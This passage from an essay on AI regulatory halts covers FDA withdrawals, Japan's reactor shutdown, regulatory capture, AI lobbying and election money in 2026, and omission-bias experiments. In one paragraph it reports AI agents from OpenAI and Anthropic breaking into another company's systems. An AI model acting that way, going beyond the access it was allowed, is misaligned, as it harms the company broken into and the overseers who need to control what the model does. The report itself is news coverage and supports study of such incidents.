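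The danger was real. By March 2022 the FDA had confirmed 60 cases, nine of them fatal, and in May it restricted the vaccine mainly to people who couldn't or wouldn't take another. The pause also did less harm than it would have if there had been no other vaccine, because most people could get Pfizer's or Moderna's. Many customers of a halted AI model could similarly switch to a rival's. A single-dose vaccine was harder to replace for people in remote areas or without a fixed address.

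### Japan without its reactors

Japan's halt lasted far longer. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, the country's other reactors went offline one by one, and by May 2012 none was running. Apart from two that ran for about a year, none restarted until August 2015. Utilities burned imported fossil fuels instead and raised electricity prices.

Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019), in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, compared regions of Japan where electricity prices rose by different amounts, up to 38 percent. Where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. The economists estimated 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities that held 28 percent of Japan's population. They concluded that the higher prices had killed more people than the Fukushima accident.

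*Energy Saving May Kill* (He and Tanaka, 2023) explains the deaths differently. It found extra deaths mainly on very hot days and attributes them to government energy-saving campaigns, which led people to use less air conditioning. Both studies attribute deaths to Japan's shortage of nuclear power but differ on how it caused them, so the figure of 1,280 is less certain than the general finding.

Neither estimate establishes that the halt was a mistake, because neither includes the harm that another accident might have done. In the terms used here, the economists measured part of C and did not measure pH. They also left out deaths from the extra air pollution, which would make C larger. Japan does show that a halt can cause deaths that are hard to trace to it. No family could know that an elderly relative had died because of the price of electricity, so hardly anyone could hold an official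 responsible.

### Approval gates and stop orders

One objection to using the FDA as a model for AI is that a new drug stays off the market until officials approve it, whereas an AI model already in use keeps running unless they order a halt. A timid official can therefore avoid a halt by doing nothing. If this is right, we would expect the FDA to be slow to withdraw drugs as well as slow to approve them.

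The FDA's record on withdrawals mostly fits the idea that officials are reluctant to halt a product already in use. *Market Withdrawal of New Molecular Entities* (Qureshi et al., 2011) found that of 740 new drugs approved between 1980 and 2009, only 26 had left the market for safety reasons. That could mean that the approval process screens out unsafe drugs well, so cases where withdrawal was slow are more informative. The FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that a further trial confirmed the benefit. The trial had failed by 2019. The agency proposed withdrawal in 2020, the company contested it, and Makena stayed on the market until April 2023.

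The government also has an emergency power to suspend a drug immediately as an "imminent hazard". It used this power in 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a fatal build-up of acid in the blood, and has apparently not used it on a human drug since. Carpenter adds an organizational reason for reluctance: the officials who approved a drug keep a great deal of influence over whether it stays on sale.

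Officials can be blamed for leaving a bad drug on the market. When Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because of heart attacks, a Senate committee held a hearing within two months on why the FDA hadn't acted sooner. So b can be large for a stop order too. The bigger difference is in a, since patients notice when a drug they rely on disappears.

The vaccine pause doesn't fit the pattern, because it took a product out of use within days. But nobody lost a daily medicine, and good substitutes were available. Japan's reactors don't fit neatly either. Each one had to shut down for inspection about every 13 months, and after Fukushima it needed official and local approval to restart. Most of the halt therefore came from withholding permission to restart idle reactors rather than ordering running ones to stop.

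Something similar could happen with AI. Developers replace their frontier models every few months, so an official who never withdrew a model but was slow to clear new ones would soon be holding back most frontier models. On this evidence, officials are likely to halt too much before release and too little once a model is in use. The bias before release should be weaker than for drugs, though, because the developer and customers who have heard about the model know what they are losing. People who would have benefited from what others built with it do not.

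### Halts that nobody lifts

Lifting a halt is an approval, and the official who lifts it will take the blame if something then goes wrong, so a halt can stay in place long after it was meant to end. Several critics of an AI pause worry about this outcome, although they usually mean a long halt on training across the whole industry, which is a much bigger step than withdrawing one company's model.

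The economist Robin Hanson opposes rules for pausing AI partly because he expects powerful regulators to block change indefinitely. He sees little sign that researchers are close to a dramatic advance in controlling AI, so he doubts that a pause would produce anything that could end it. Hanson also thinks it unlikely that AIs will kill everyone soon, and he would see great value in a successful AI civilization, even one without humans. He would rather make people and companies pay for the damage their AIs cause.

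Few officials will share his view of a world without humans, and the potential loss is much larger if that view is rejected. His doubt about sudden breakthroughs is more persuasive, but a pause could help even without a breakthrough, because companies in a hurry make careless mistakes and more time would let them apply precautions they already know about. Liability can't work after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay or collect damages.

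Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, argued in 2023 that a brief pause could easily become an indefinite one. He estimated a 10 to 50 percent chance of open-ended legal restrictions that delay advanced AI by more than ten years. One of his examples was Germany, which suspended its oldest reactors for three months after Fukushima and ended up abandoning nuclear power. He acknowledged that other moratoriums had ended quickly, such as the one biologists adopted in 1974 on combining DNA from different species. He expected an AI pause to be more like Germany's because nobody knows how to prove a model safe if it might be hiding its intentions.

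That is a good reason to worry about a halt that can end only with proof of safety. The vaccine pause ended in ten days because officials were waiting for something they could get, a count of cases to weigh against the vaccine's benefits. A halt that lasts until a developer fixes a particular flaw, or until testers finish a set list of tests, can end in a similar way.

Barnett also feared the surveillance that a lasting ban would require. As training gets cheaper, more people can do it, and enforcers would have to watch all of them. *AI pause will likely backfire* warns that the global institutions needed to enforce a pause could lead to permanent tyranny. People still make this argument. *DealBook AGI panel* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the technology entrepreneur Max Hodak said in November that a ban on training would need "an exhaustive surveillance state". He was responding to Dan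 Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who wanted a pause.

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that regulation could stifle AI without changing the rest of society. American nuclear power has barely grown since 1990, and holding it back didn't require a police state. The comparison is imperfect because a reactor is much harder to hide than a computer. But frontier training still takes large data centers, and the Commerce Department needed no surveillance to take Anthropic's models offline in June. The fear of tyranny applies to a worldwide ban lasting decades, which no official today has the power to order.

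A pause might become permanent even if officials were eager to end it. The pseudonymous writer wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that AI progress depends on a surge of investment that would be hard to restart, so a pause would probably cause an "AI winter", a long slump in the field. Katja Grace (2026) thinks, in *Live disagreements with people around me*, that people are unlikely to give up on something so valuable for very long, and that the stakes of stopping too much are tiny compared with those of stopping too little.

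Grace is probably right that investors would return to a technology that had already proved profitable, though perhaps not quickly. Her claim about the stakes concerns C/H, society's own threshold. If AI could plausibly kill everyone, that threshold is very low, and many halts that look excessive to Barnett or Hanson would be justified. But officials might still order halts for bad reasons or stop the wrong models.

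### Modest rules now, panicked rules later

In *AI Governance by Phone Call*, Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) gave a different reason to fear excessive halts. Writing in May, just after President Trump called off the signing of his voluntary review order, they argued that without an orderly process, the White House would improvise a response under immense political pressure after the first serious AI-enabled cyberattack. In their view, industry allies who welcomed the cancellation were therefore inviting harsher rules later.

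The argument fits Japan, where officials kept reactors running for decades and then went without nearly all of them for years. It also suggests that the same officials could be too lax before a disaster and too strict after it. Nobody can point to a victim until the disaster happens. Once people can, b rises sharply, and a falls because few people will criticize an official for being careful.

Frazier and Rozenshtein admit that a modest program can grow into a mandatory one, which is what opponents of the order feared. Events since then partly support both sides. The voluntary process that Trump did sign in June soon worked much like licensing, as the opponents had predicted. But the modest rules didn't stop officials from improvising, since Commerce acted against Anthropic's models that same month entirely outside the new process.

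## The view that industry pressure decides

A developer that faces a halt can fight it by hiring lobbyists, giving money to politicians and telling the official's superiors that the danger is exaggerated. Some people think this pressure matters more than blame from the public, which usually hears about such decisions late, if at all.

### Why industries organize

Mancur Olson argued that small groups get their way because each member has more at stake than each member of a large group. Suppose a halt would cost five developers a total of $10 billion, and a $50 million lobbying campaign would prevent it. A developer facing a fifth of the losses would save $2 billion, so it would gain from funding the whole campaign even if the other four paid nothing. Now suppose the halt would spare 100 million people an average of $200 each in expected harm. Together they have twice as much at stake as the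 developers, but none of them will spend $50 million to save $200, and each can hope that someone else will act.

Large groups do sometimes organize. Olson thought they usually managed it by offering benefits that only members get, such as the cheap insurance some professional associations sell. A rich donor who cares about the cause can also pay for everyone.

The economist George Stigler went further in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971). He treated regulation as an exchange in which politicians get the votes and money they need, and an industry gets subsidies, protection from new competitors and restrictions on competing products. He concluded that regulation is, as a rule, "acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit.

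One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads wanted low limits because trucks were taking their freight, and farmers who owned trucks wanted high ones. States where farmers had more trucks tended to allow heavier loads, as did states where railroads carried goods over long distances and trucks threatened them less.

Stigler was mostly explaining why industries ask for regulation, so his theory doesn't imply that they will oppose every halt. An established developer might fight a halt on its own model but welcome one on a competitor's, and it might also welcome an expensive licensing system that kept out newcomers.

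The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought Stigler had described only some regulation. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies by whether few or many people bear the costs and whether few or many get the benefits.

| | A few people benefit | Many people benefit |
|---|---|---|
| A few people pay | Interest-group politics: organized groups fight each other | Entrepreneurial politics: little happens unless somebody rouses the public |
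| Many people pay | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually get what they want | Majoritarian politics: general opinion matters most |

A halt on frontier AI mostly belongs under entrepreneurial politics, since it would burden a few people and benefit many. Wilson expected such policies to fail unless someone dramatized the danger, usually with help from a scandal or a disaster. Ralph Nader did this for car safety, and Congress passed a safety law in 1966 although the manufacturers had resisted regulation for years. But Nader could point to people who had died in car crashes. Wilson also worried that after such a victory the public would lose interest while the industry went on dealing with the agency every week. An official deciding whether to use an existing stop power is in that later period.

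The classification also depends on the kind of halt. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use spreads the cost widely. Stopping a single company's model gives its competitors new customers, so there may be an organized group in favor of the halt as well as one against it.

### How pressure reaches an official

Money is the most obvious way for companies to influence officials. The officials who could halt a model are mostly appointed and have no campaigns to pay for, but companies can give to the president who appointed them or to the members of Congress who set their budgets. Jobs are another way, since an official may hope to work for the industry later or may have come from it.

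Officials also depend on the industry for information. A developer knows its own model better than anyone in government does, and can choose which test results to emphasize. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that AI is likely to see more regulatory capture than most industries because of this knowledge gap, rapid innovation, and the concentration of resources in a few firms.

Industry influence is hardest to notice when it works through a shared outlook. An official who has spent years among technologists and believes the United States must stay ahead of China, almost regardless of the consequences, may oppose a halt without anybody asking them to. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes the related point that capture can happen without corruption.

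These channels work especially well when the power to order a halt belongs to one official whom everyone in the industry can name. If a law required a halt under certain conditions, a company that wanted to escape it would have to persuade majorities in both houses of Congress to change the law. If the halt depends on one person's judgment, the company only has to persuade that person, or that person's boss, and a phone call might be enough. (Journalists and investigators can watch one official more easily too, which makes the pressure riskier to apply.)

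### Adding pressure to the threshold

The threshold formula from earlier can include pressure as an extra cost of ordering a halt. Call it L, and count it in the same way as blame, as the amount of loss that would trouble the official equally. The official now halts when

p > (aC + L)/((b + g)H)

In the earlier example, the official expected $80 billion of blame for a halt and would order one only if the chance of disaster was above 6.7 percent. If L is $40 billion, the official's expected loss from ordering a halt rises to $120 billion and the threshold to 10 percent. Industry pressure would then stop an official who put the chance of disaster at 8 percent from ordering a halt.

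L measures how much industry pressure troubles an official, not how much the company spends. A call from the president costs nothing and may trouble the official more than any donation.

A given amount of industry pressure matters most when the halt is cheap. If the halt in the example cost $10 billion instead of $100 billion, society's threshold would be 0.1 percent, and lopsided blame would raise the official's to about 0.7 percent. The same $40 billion of pressure would then raise the official's threshold to 4 percent. Companies would probably fight a short pause less hard than a long one, unless they feared the precedent. Officials may still find small halts harder to order than their cost suggests.

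Information, unlike pressure, changes the official's estimate of p. If the developer convinces an official that an 8 percent risk is really 4 percent, the official will refuse the halt even when L is zero. L can also be negative, if competitors or angry voters push for the halt. An L of minus $40 billion would lower the threshold in the original example to 3.3 percent.

### The senators and Lincoln Savings

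The best-known American case of politicians pressing a regulator on a company's behalf involves Lincoln Savings and Loan, a California lender. A company run by the property developer Charles Keating bought it in 1984. Savings and loans traditionally took deposits and lent the money to home buyers, and the federal government insured the deposits. Keating used Lincoln's deposits to buy land, shares and risky bonds, and its assets grew from about $1 billion to more than $5 billion in four years. His company would keep any profits from these investments, but the government's insurance fund would have to repay the depositors if they failed.

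The Federal Home Loan Bank Board, which regulated these lenders, adopted a rule in 1985 to limit such investments. Lincoln exceeded the limit by about $600 million, and in 1986 examiners from the San Francisco office began a long inspection. Keating responded by seeking influence through several channels. His lawyers hired Alan Greenspan, then a private economist, who told the regulators that Lincoln was soundly run and posed no foreseeable risk to the insurance fund. President Reagan appointed Lee Henkel, a lawyer with business ties to Keating, to the three-member board. The board's chairman, Edwin Gray, later said that Keating had also tried to hire him.

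Keating and his associates gave about $1.3 million to the campaigns and favored causes of five senators: Alan Cranston, Dennis DeConcini, John Glenn, John McCain and Donald Riegle. On April 2, 1987, Gray went without staff to DeConcini's office, where four of the senators were waiting. By Gray's account, they suggested that he withdraw the investment rule in return for Lincoln making more home loans. The senators disputed this. Gray told them he didn't know the details of the case and that they should talk to his San Francisco staff.

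All five senators met with those regulators a week later. One of the regulators, William Black, took notes that read almost like a transcript. The senators wanted to know why the inspection had taken so long, and the regulators told them they were about to refer the case to the Justice Department for possible criminal charges. McCain did nothing more for Keating.

In May 1987 the San Francisco office recommended that the government take control of Lincoln. Gray's term ended the next month, and his successor, Danny Wall, did not act on the recommendation. In 1988 the board took the case away from San Francisco and started again with examiners from Washington. Lincoln's parent company went bankrupt in April 1989, and the government seized Lincoln the next day, almost two years after the recommendation. The failure cost taxpayers about $3 billion. More than 20,000 people, many of them retired,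 lost most of the money they had put into the parent company's bonds, which they had often bought at Lincoln's own branches.

The senators may not have caused the delay. Gray, the official they pressed in person, didn't give way. Wall, who did delay, said they had not influenced him, and the insurance fund was running out of money to close failing lenders, which gave him another reason to wait. Lincoln was also already in trouble by 1987, so the delay accounts for only part of the $3 billion. But a new chairman who knew what had happened to Gray would have had good reason to be wary of Lincoln.

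The people who applied or tolerated the pressure eventually faced consequences. Wall resigned in 1989. In 1991 the Senate Ethics Committee reprimanded Cranston and criticized the other four less severely, and three of the five never ran for the Senate again. In the formula, the chance of such a scandal reduces L, because giving way to a company's friends carries its own risk.

### Early research on AI companies

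*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) examines how AI companies were influencing American policy in early 2024, before they spent much on elections. Kevin Wei held 17 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes each, mostly with people from universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. One interviewee was a congressional staffer and another had been one. No interviewee worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Wei showed the interviewees a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most.

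| Channel | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|
| Influencing which issues policymakers consider | 15 of 17 |
| Direct advocacy | 13 |
| Influence over academic research | 10 |
| Controlling the information officials receive | 9 |
| The high status of people in the industry | 7 |
| Influence over the media | 7 |

Most interviewees worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none, rather than the strict rules against newcomers that Stigler had in mind. Most also thought the industry had not yet captured American AI policy.

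The study collected the opinions of well-informed people, few of whom had worked in government, and they talked much more about the content of rules than about enforcement. A halt is usually an act of enforcement, so the study is only indirect evidence about halts. It does suggest that information and the choice of topics may matter more than donations, which are easier to count. If nobody has encouraged officials to consider a halt, industry doesn't need to argue against one.

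Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They drew up a list of 27 mechanisms of capture, searched 100 news articles for them and found 249 instances. The most common arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, creates red tape and harms the national interest. They want policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, although they say their study does not measure how much of it there is. News articles are also a limited guide, because journalists can report a company's public statements more easily than its chief executive's phone calls.

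### The signing that Trump called off

President Trump used a version of the national-interest argument on May 21, 2026, when he called off the signing of an executive order on AI. Like the order he signed in June, the draft was voluntary, but it would have given the government up to 90 days with the most powerful models before release. According to Frazier and Rozenshtein, the White House had invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch the signing, then canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already flying in. Trump told reporters that the United States was ahead of China and that he didn't want to get in the way.

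David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had been Trump's adviser on AI until March, had called the president that morning. Sacks had attended official briefings on the order that week and had reportedly indicated that he wouldn't oppose it, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). On the call, he told Trump that voluntary vetting could turn into licensing and that a later administration could make it compulsory. White House staff did not know about the call in advance.

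Accounts of who else was involved conflict. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI both spoke with Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* carries denials from Musk, who said Trump spoke to him only after deciding not to sign, and from Meta, which said the same about Zuckerberg. Semafor, citing people familiar with the matter, credited all three men and said they succeeded because officials at the National Economic Council and in the vice president's office already agreed with them.

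One of Axios's sources said the main reason for the delay was that Trump "just hates regulation". If that is right, the lobbyists were pressing a president who already leaned their way, and he might have canceled the signing after a call from anyone who gave him a reason. But he had been ready to sign until that morning, so the call probably affected at least the timing.

The industry wasn't united either. Kahn reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order. More than 60 of Trump's allies, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, wanted a tougher order and had signed a letter that week asking for mandatory tests and approval before release.

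Associated Press' *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) reported that the order Trump signed 12 days later allowed up to a month. According to Gulf News, technology companies had wanted to cut the original 90 days to 14, so they got most of the reduction they wanted. The pressure delayed a mild policy by less than two weeks and seems to have weakened it, but did not prevent it. It also did not stop the Commerce Department from taking Anthropic's models offline later in June.

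### Donations to the president

Technology companies and their executives donated more than $300 million to Trump's 2024 campaign effort and MAGA Inc, a political committee that supports him, according to Reuters' *Trump’s tech ties come under fire after AI agents go rogue* (2026). Musk spent over $250 million to help Trump win in 2024, so most of the total may have come from him, and he also has rocket and car businesses.

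People with a direct stake in frontier AI have given less, though their donations are still large for individuals. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave MAGA Inc $25 million in 2025. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in OpenAI, and its two founders have given the committee $12 million since Trump's second inauguration. Musk, Asha Jadeja (a Google investor) and Stephen Schwarzman (whose firm Blackstone invests in AI data centers) each gave at least $5 million in 2025.

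Reuters published these figures in August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic had found similar break-ins by its own models. Bannon and the Democratic senator Ron Wyden both blamed the government's limited response on its closeness to the industry. Bannon's complaint is more interesting because he is a longtime Trump ally. Neither showed that a donation had changed a decision.

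### What the election money bought

The industry also spent heavily on the November 2026 congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats.

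Two networks with opposing aims did much of the spending. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single national standard, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $25 million from the Brockmans. Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, received $1 million from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic also gave millions to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on condition that none of the money went to elections.

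Their biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the state's AI safety law and was running in a Democratic primary for the House. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. (Sledge's total for the two is slightly lower, at $21.3 million.) Bores lost, but this doesn't show that opposing AI companies ends careers, because he had almost twice as much AI money behind him as against him. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*).

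The table shows some of the other races, with figures from Sataua and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*. It also includes two smaller groups: the Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, and the Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group.

| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-center group | Graham lost |
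| Florida 25th, House | Leading the Future, $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz; Public First, $857,000 for Scott Singer | Moskowitz won |
| Colorado 8th, House | Public First, $600,000 against Gabe Evans | Evans lost |
| Montana 1st, House | Leading the Future, $590,000 for Aaron Flint | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina 1st, House | Leading the Future, $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout in her primary; Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
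| Nebraska, Senate | Public First, about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts | Ricketts won |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 for Susan Collins | Collins lost |

White puts the South Carolina total lower, at about $4.1 million. Graham's opponent, Annie Andrews, made the money a campaign issue and called Graham "Data Center Darline".

Neither network did well in close races, but the results don't prove that AI money repels voters. Democrats won both houses of Congress by wide margins, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), and many of the losing candidates were Republicans who might have lost anyway. Leading the Future also mostly stayed out of close general elections. It spent about $10 million after the primaries, largely on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million unspent, by Stan's account.

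Spending on safe seats can help an industry even though it doesn't change who wins. It rewards friendly politicians and gives the industry a high success rate that may frighten others. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, illustrates this with Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC and the model for the AI networks. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their influence in Congress from fear, and that lawmakers now have less reason to be afraid.

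This is only indirectly relevant to halts, because the Commerce Secretary isn't elected. A president or senator who fears an industry's money can pass the pressure on to the official, as the five senators did for Keating. If politicians fear that money less after November, L should be smaller in 2027 than in 2026. In October, before the election, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

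### Lobbying in Brussels

European officials face similar pressure, though it comes less through campaign money and more through arguments over draft laws. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) describes how Google, Microsoft and others urged the EU to regulate the businesses that build products on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make the models. One of Wei's interviewees described attempts to exempt more open-source models from the AI Act and to raise the amount of computing power at which its strictest rules begin. The companies didn't get everything they wanted, since the Act regulates model makers.

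The lobbying then turned to how the Commission would apply the Act. In October 2025 the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that the technology industry was spending €151 million a year on lobbying EU institutions, a third more than in 2023. The next month the Commission proposed to delay the Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants. Birhane and colleagues say the Commission uncritically adopted the industry's call to "simplify" the Act. They also say successive drafts of a code of practice for general-purpose models became weaker until protections for human rights were optional.

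Industry jobs for former officials matter in Europe too. Cédric O, France's former minister for digital affairs, became an adviser to the French AI developer Mistral and a shareholder in the company.

The Commission's proposed delay mainly concerned high-risk uses, so it left the power to withdraw a frontier model in place. Industry pressure may have more effect on whether the Commission ever uses that power than on the text of the law, and outsiders will find that effect harder to see.

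### When companies want different things

The split between the two election networks is a problem for any simple theory of regulatory capture. If Anthropic pays for campaigns for safeguards and OpenAI's president pays for campaigns against them, their efforts partly cancel out. OpenAI isn't consistently on one side, either. Semafor reported in May that the company supported the federal review order and was pushing for regulation in the states.

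But a company can support regulation in general and still fight a halt on its own model. Anthropic and OpenAI both favored a voluntary review that they would have helped run. Neither has an obvious reason to welcome an order that stops its sales while its rivals keep selling. Olson's logic applies most strongly to one company defending one product, since that company bears most of the loss and has no trouble organizing itself.

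Competitors may instead push for a halt. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, describes how established firms use regulation to raise their rivals' costs and so gain customers or charge more. A halt on a rival's best model would do this very effectively. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* adds that AI threatens the incomes of many established groups, including lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies, who could press a regulator for their own reasons. Under such pressure L is negative, and an official might order an unneeded halt because the people asking for it would profit.

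Such pressure will often look respectable. A competitor with good engineers may be the first to find that a model is dangerous, and its warning may be correct even if its motives are selfish. An official can't ignore the warning, but can ask someone without a stake in the outcome to repeat the test.

### What would count as proof

Contact between officials and companies is not by itself evidence of capture. Officials need to talk to developers to understand what a halt would involve, and sometimes the developer is right that no halt is needed. Draft policies also fail for many reasons. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* concerns a plan for a self-regulatory body for frontier developers, and such a plan could stall because of lobbying, bureaucratic rivalry or a bad draft.

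In *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), which he edited with the historian David Moss, Daniel Carpenter argues that people who allege capture should first say what the public interest requires, in a form that others can dispute. They should then show that policy moved away from it and toward what the industry wanted, and that the industry deliberately sought this shift by means that could plausibly have worked. Carpenter also distinguishes the capture that Stigler described, in which firms use strict rules to keep out competitors, from "corrosive" capture, in which they weaken rules that apply to themselves. Capture that prevented a halt would usually be corrosive, while a halt that a competitor arranged would fit Stigler's description.

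Lincoln Savings comes close to meeting this standard. The public plainly had an interest in protecting the insurance fund, the regulators' staff had recommended a takeover in writing, and Keating said openly that he hoped his donations had influenced the senators. The remaining doubt is why Wall waited. The canceled signing is a weaker case. Sacks clearly tried to stop the order and the later version was milder, but people disagree about whether the public needed 90 days of testing, and Trump may have wanted a milder order anyway.

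Comparing how officials treat similar models from different companies would be more informative. In May, Kahn reported that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving its Mythos model to more companies but had looked less closely at OpenAI's expansion of access to GPT-5.5, although tests found that model almost as capable. OpenAI's president was a major donor to MAGA Inc, whereas Anthropic had fallen out with the government by refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. This looks like favoritism, but the donations did not buy lasting protection, since a month later the administration also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. Two companies are too few to separate the effects of the donations, the quarrel, and real differences between the models.

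Researchers know less about the lobbying of agencies than about the lobbying of legislatures. *Delegation and Lobbying* (2025) notes that few studies directly examine lobbying over agency rules, where officials have the most discretion and depend most on the industry's expertise. Internal records would help, especially any showing that staff recommended a halt and a superior refused after a call from the company. Congress may obtain some of these records. WilmerHale, a law firm that advises companies on congressional investigations, expects the new Democratic majorities to use hearings and subpoenas to examine whether industry pressure influenced decisions on chip exports, as well as companies' financial ties to the administration.

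## Whether people blame harmful action more than harmful inaction

The first two views disagree about how people assign blame. In the threshold formula, officials halt too little if a, the share of a halt's cost that people hold against them, is larger than b and g combined, and too much if a is smaller. Psychologists have studied a simpler version of this problem for decades, in which an action and a failure to act do the same harm and people judge which is worse.

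### The vaccine experiments

In 1990 the psychologists Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron asked people to imagine a flu epidemic that would kill 10 of every 10,000 children. A vaccine would prevent the flu but kill some children itself. Each person gave the highest vaccine death rate at which they would still vaccinate their own child. A parent who only wanted the child to survive should accept up to 9 deaths in 10,000, but most people gave a much lower number. *Reference points and omission bias* (Baron and Ritov, 1994) reports that the average among these people was about 5. Some would accept no risk from the vaccine.

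Someone who accepts only 5 vaccine deaths to avoid 10 flu deaths counts each vaccine death as much as two flu deaths. If the public judged officials this way, a/(b + g) would be 2, and an official's halting threshold would be 2 percent where society's was 1 percent. That is a much smaller distortion than in the earlier invented example, where the official's threshold was 6.7 percent. If blame is as lopsided as in that example, most of the imbalance must come from something other than omission bias, such as how easily people can trace the losses from a halt to the official.

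People were more reluctant to vaccinate when they couldn't learn a relevant fact, even though the overall risk was the same. *Reluctance to Vaccinate* (Ritov, Baron and Sunstein, 2012) describes a version in which some children belonged to a group at risk of death, but no test could show which ones. An official who knows that a better safety test exists, but can't get the result before deciding, may feel a similar reluctance.

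People became much less reluctant to vaccinate when they learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. They seem to object to creating new victims. A halt usually creates new victims, because most of the businesses that lose a model would not have been hurt by an attack. Baron and Ritov mention a similar objection, from 1972, to weakening hurricanes by seeding their clouds. Even if the total damage fell, the altered storm would hurt different people, and whoever ordered the seeding would be responsible for that harm.

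People's answers to these hypothetical questions are somewhat related to what they do. Baron and Ritov cite a study in which mothers who showed the bias were more resistant to the real vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. *Nudging Immunity* describes another study in which adults who showed a stronger bias were less likely to take a free flu vaccine.

But the bias may be less common than the vaccine experiments suggest. In *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*, Connolly and Reb (2003) questioned 103 students and 192 other adults, and a clear majority of each group chose to vaccinate when the two risks were balanced. They identified problems with the earlier measures that could make people look more opposed to vaccination than they were. One possible problem, according to *No evidence that omission and confirmation biases affect the perception and recall*, is that answers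 ranged from 0 to 10 deaths. On such a scale, people who answer carelessly will nearly always look reluctant to vaccinate. Connolly and Reb concluded that people choose whichever option they expect to regret less, which is vaccinating for some and not vaccinating for others. Few participants mentioned action or inaction when explaining their choices.

### Blaming somebody else

Officials worry about how other people will judge them, so experiments in which people judge a stranger are more relevant. In a story from a 1991 study by Baron, Mark Spranca and Elisa Minsk, a tennis player called John is about to play Ivan Lendl and knows that Lendl is allergic to cayenne pepper. In one ending, John recommends a salad dressing that contains it. In another, Lendl picks the dressing himself and John says nothing. Ten of the 33 participants thought John behaved worse when he recommended the dressing.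 Most saw no difference, and none thought his silence was worse.

Those participants read both endings, so they could compare them. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, repeated the experiment with 313 Americans, each of whom read only one version of the story. They also used a second story, about a witness to a car accident who either lies to the police or keeps quiet to protect a neighbor. People rated the harmful actions as more immoral than the harmful omissions by 0.45 to 0.47 standard deviations, and held the person who acted more responsible by 0.40 to 0.53. A difference of 0.45 means that, about 62 percent of the time, a randomly chosen participant who read about the action would give a harsher rating than a randomly chosen participant who read about the omission.

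*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 results from 13 articles and also found an average effect of 0.45. The 95 percent confidence interval is wide, from 0.14 to 0.77, and there are some signs that journals were more likely to publish positive results. The effect was stronger for judgments of morality and blame than for people's own decisions. This difference supports the view that officials order halts too rarely, because the formula depends on how much blame they expect from others.

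The characters in these stories want the harm to happen, though, and an official who orders a halt does not want hospitals to lose a useful tool. People may be more forgiving of harm that is a side effect of trying to protect them. But Jamison and colleagues found that people also see actions as more intentional than omissions, and as more clearly the cause of what follows. This probably applies to officials, because a halt is a signed and dated order, while a failure to order one can look like an oversight.

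The bias also depends on the outcome. Baron and Ritov asked 62 students to compare two investors who ended the year with the same result, one by switching shares and the other by keeping them. When the other choice would have paid more, 68 percent thought the investor who kept the shares would feel better. When the other choice would have paid less, only 39 percent thought so, and a small majority thought the investor who switched would feel better. Acting seems to make people feel worse about a bad result and perhaps somewhat better about a good one.

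This could help an official whose halt prevented a disaster, but the students knew exactly what would have happened under the other choice. People rarely know that after a halt, so the official gets the extra blame for acting but not the extra credit.

### Goalkeepers and environmental projects

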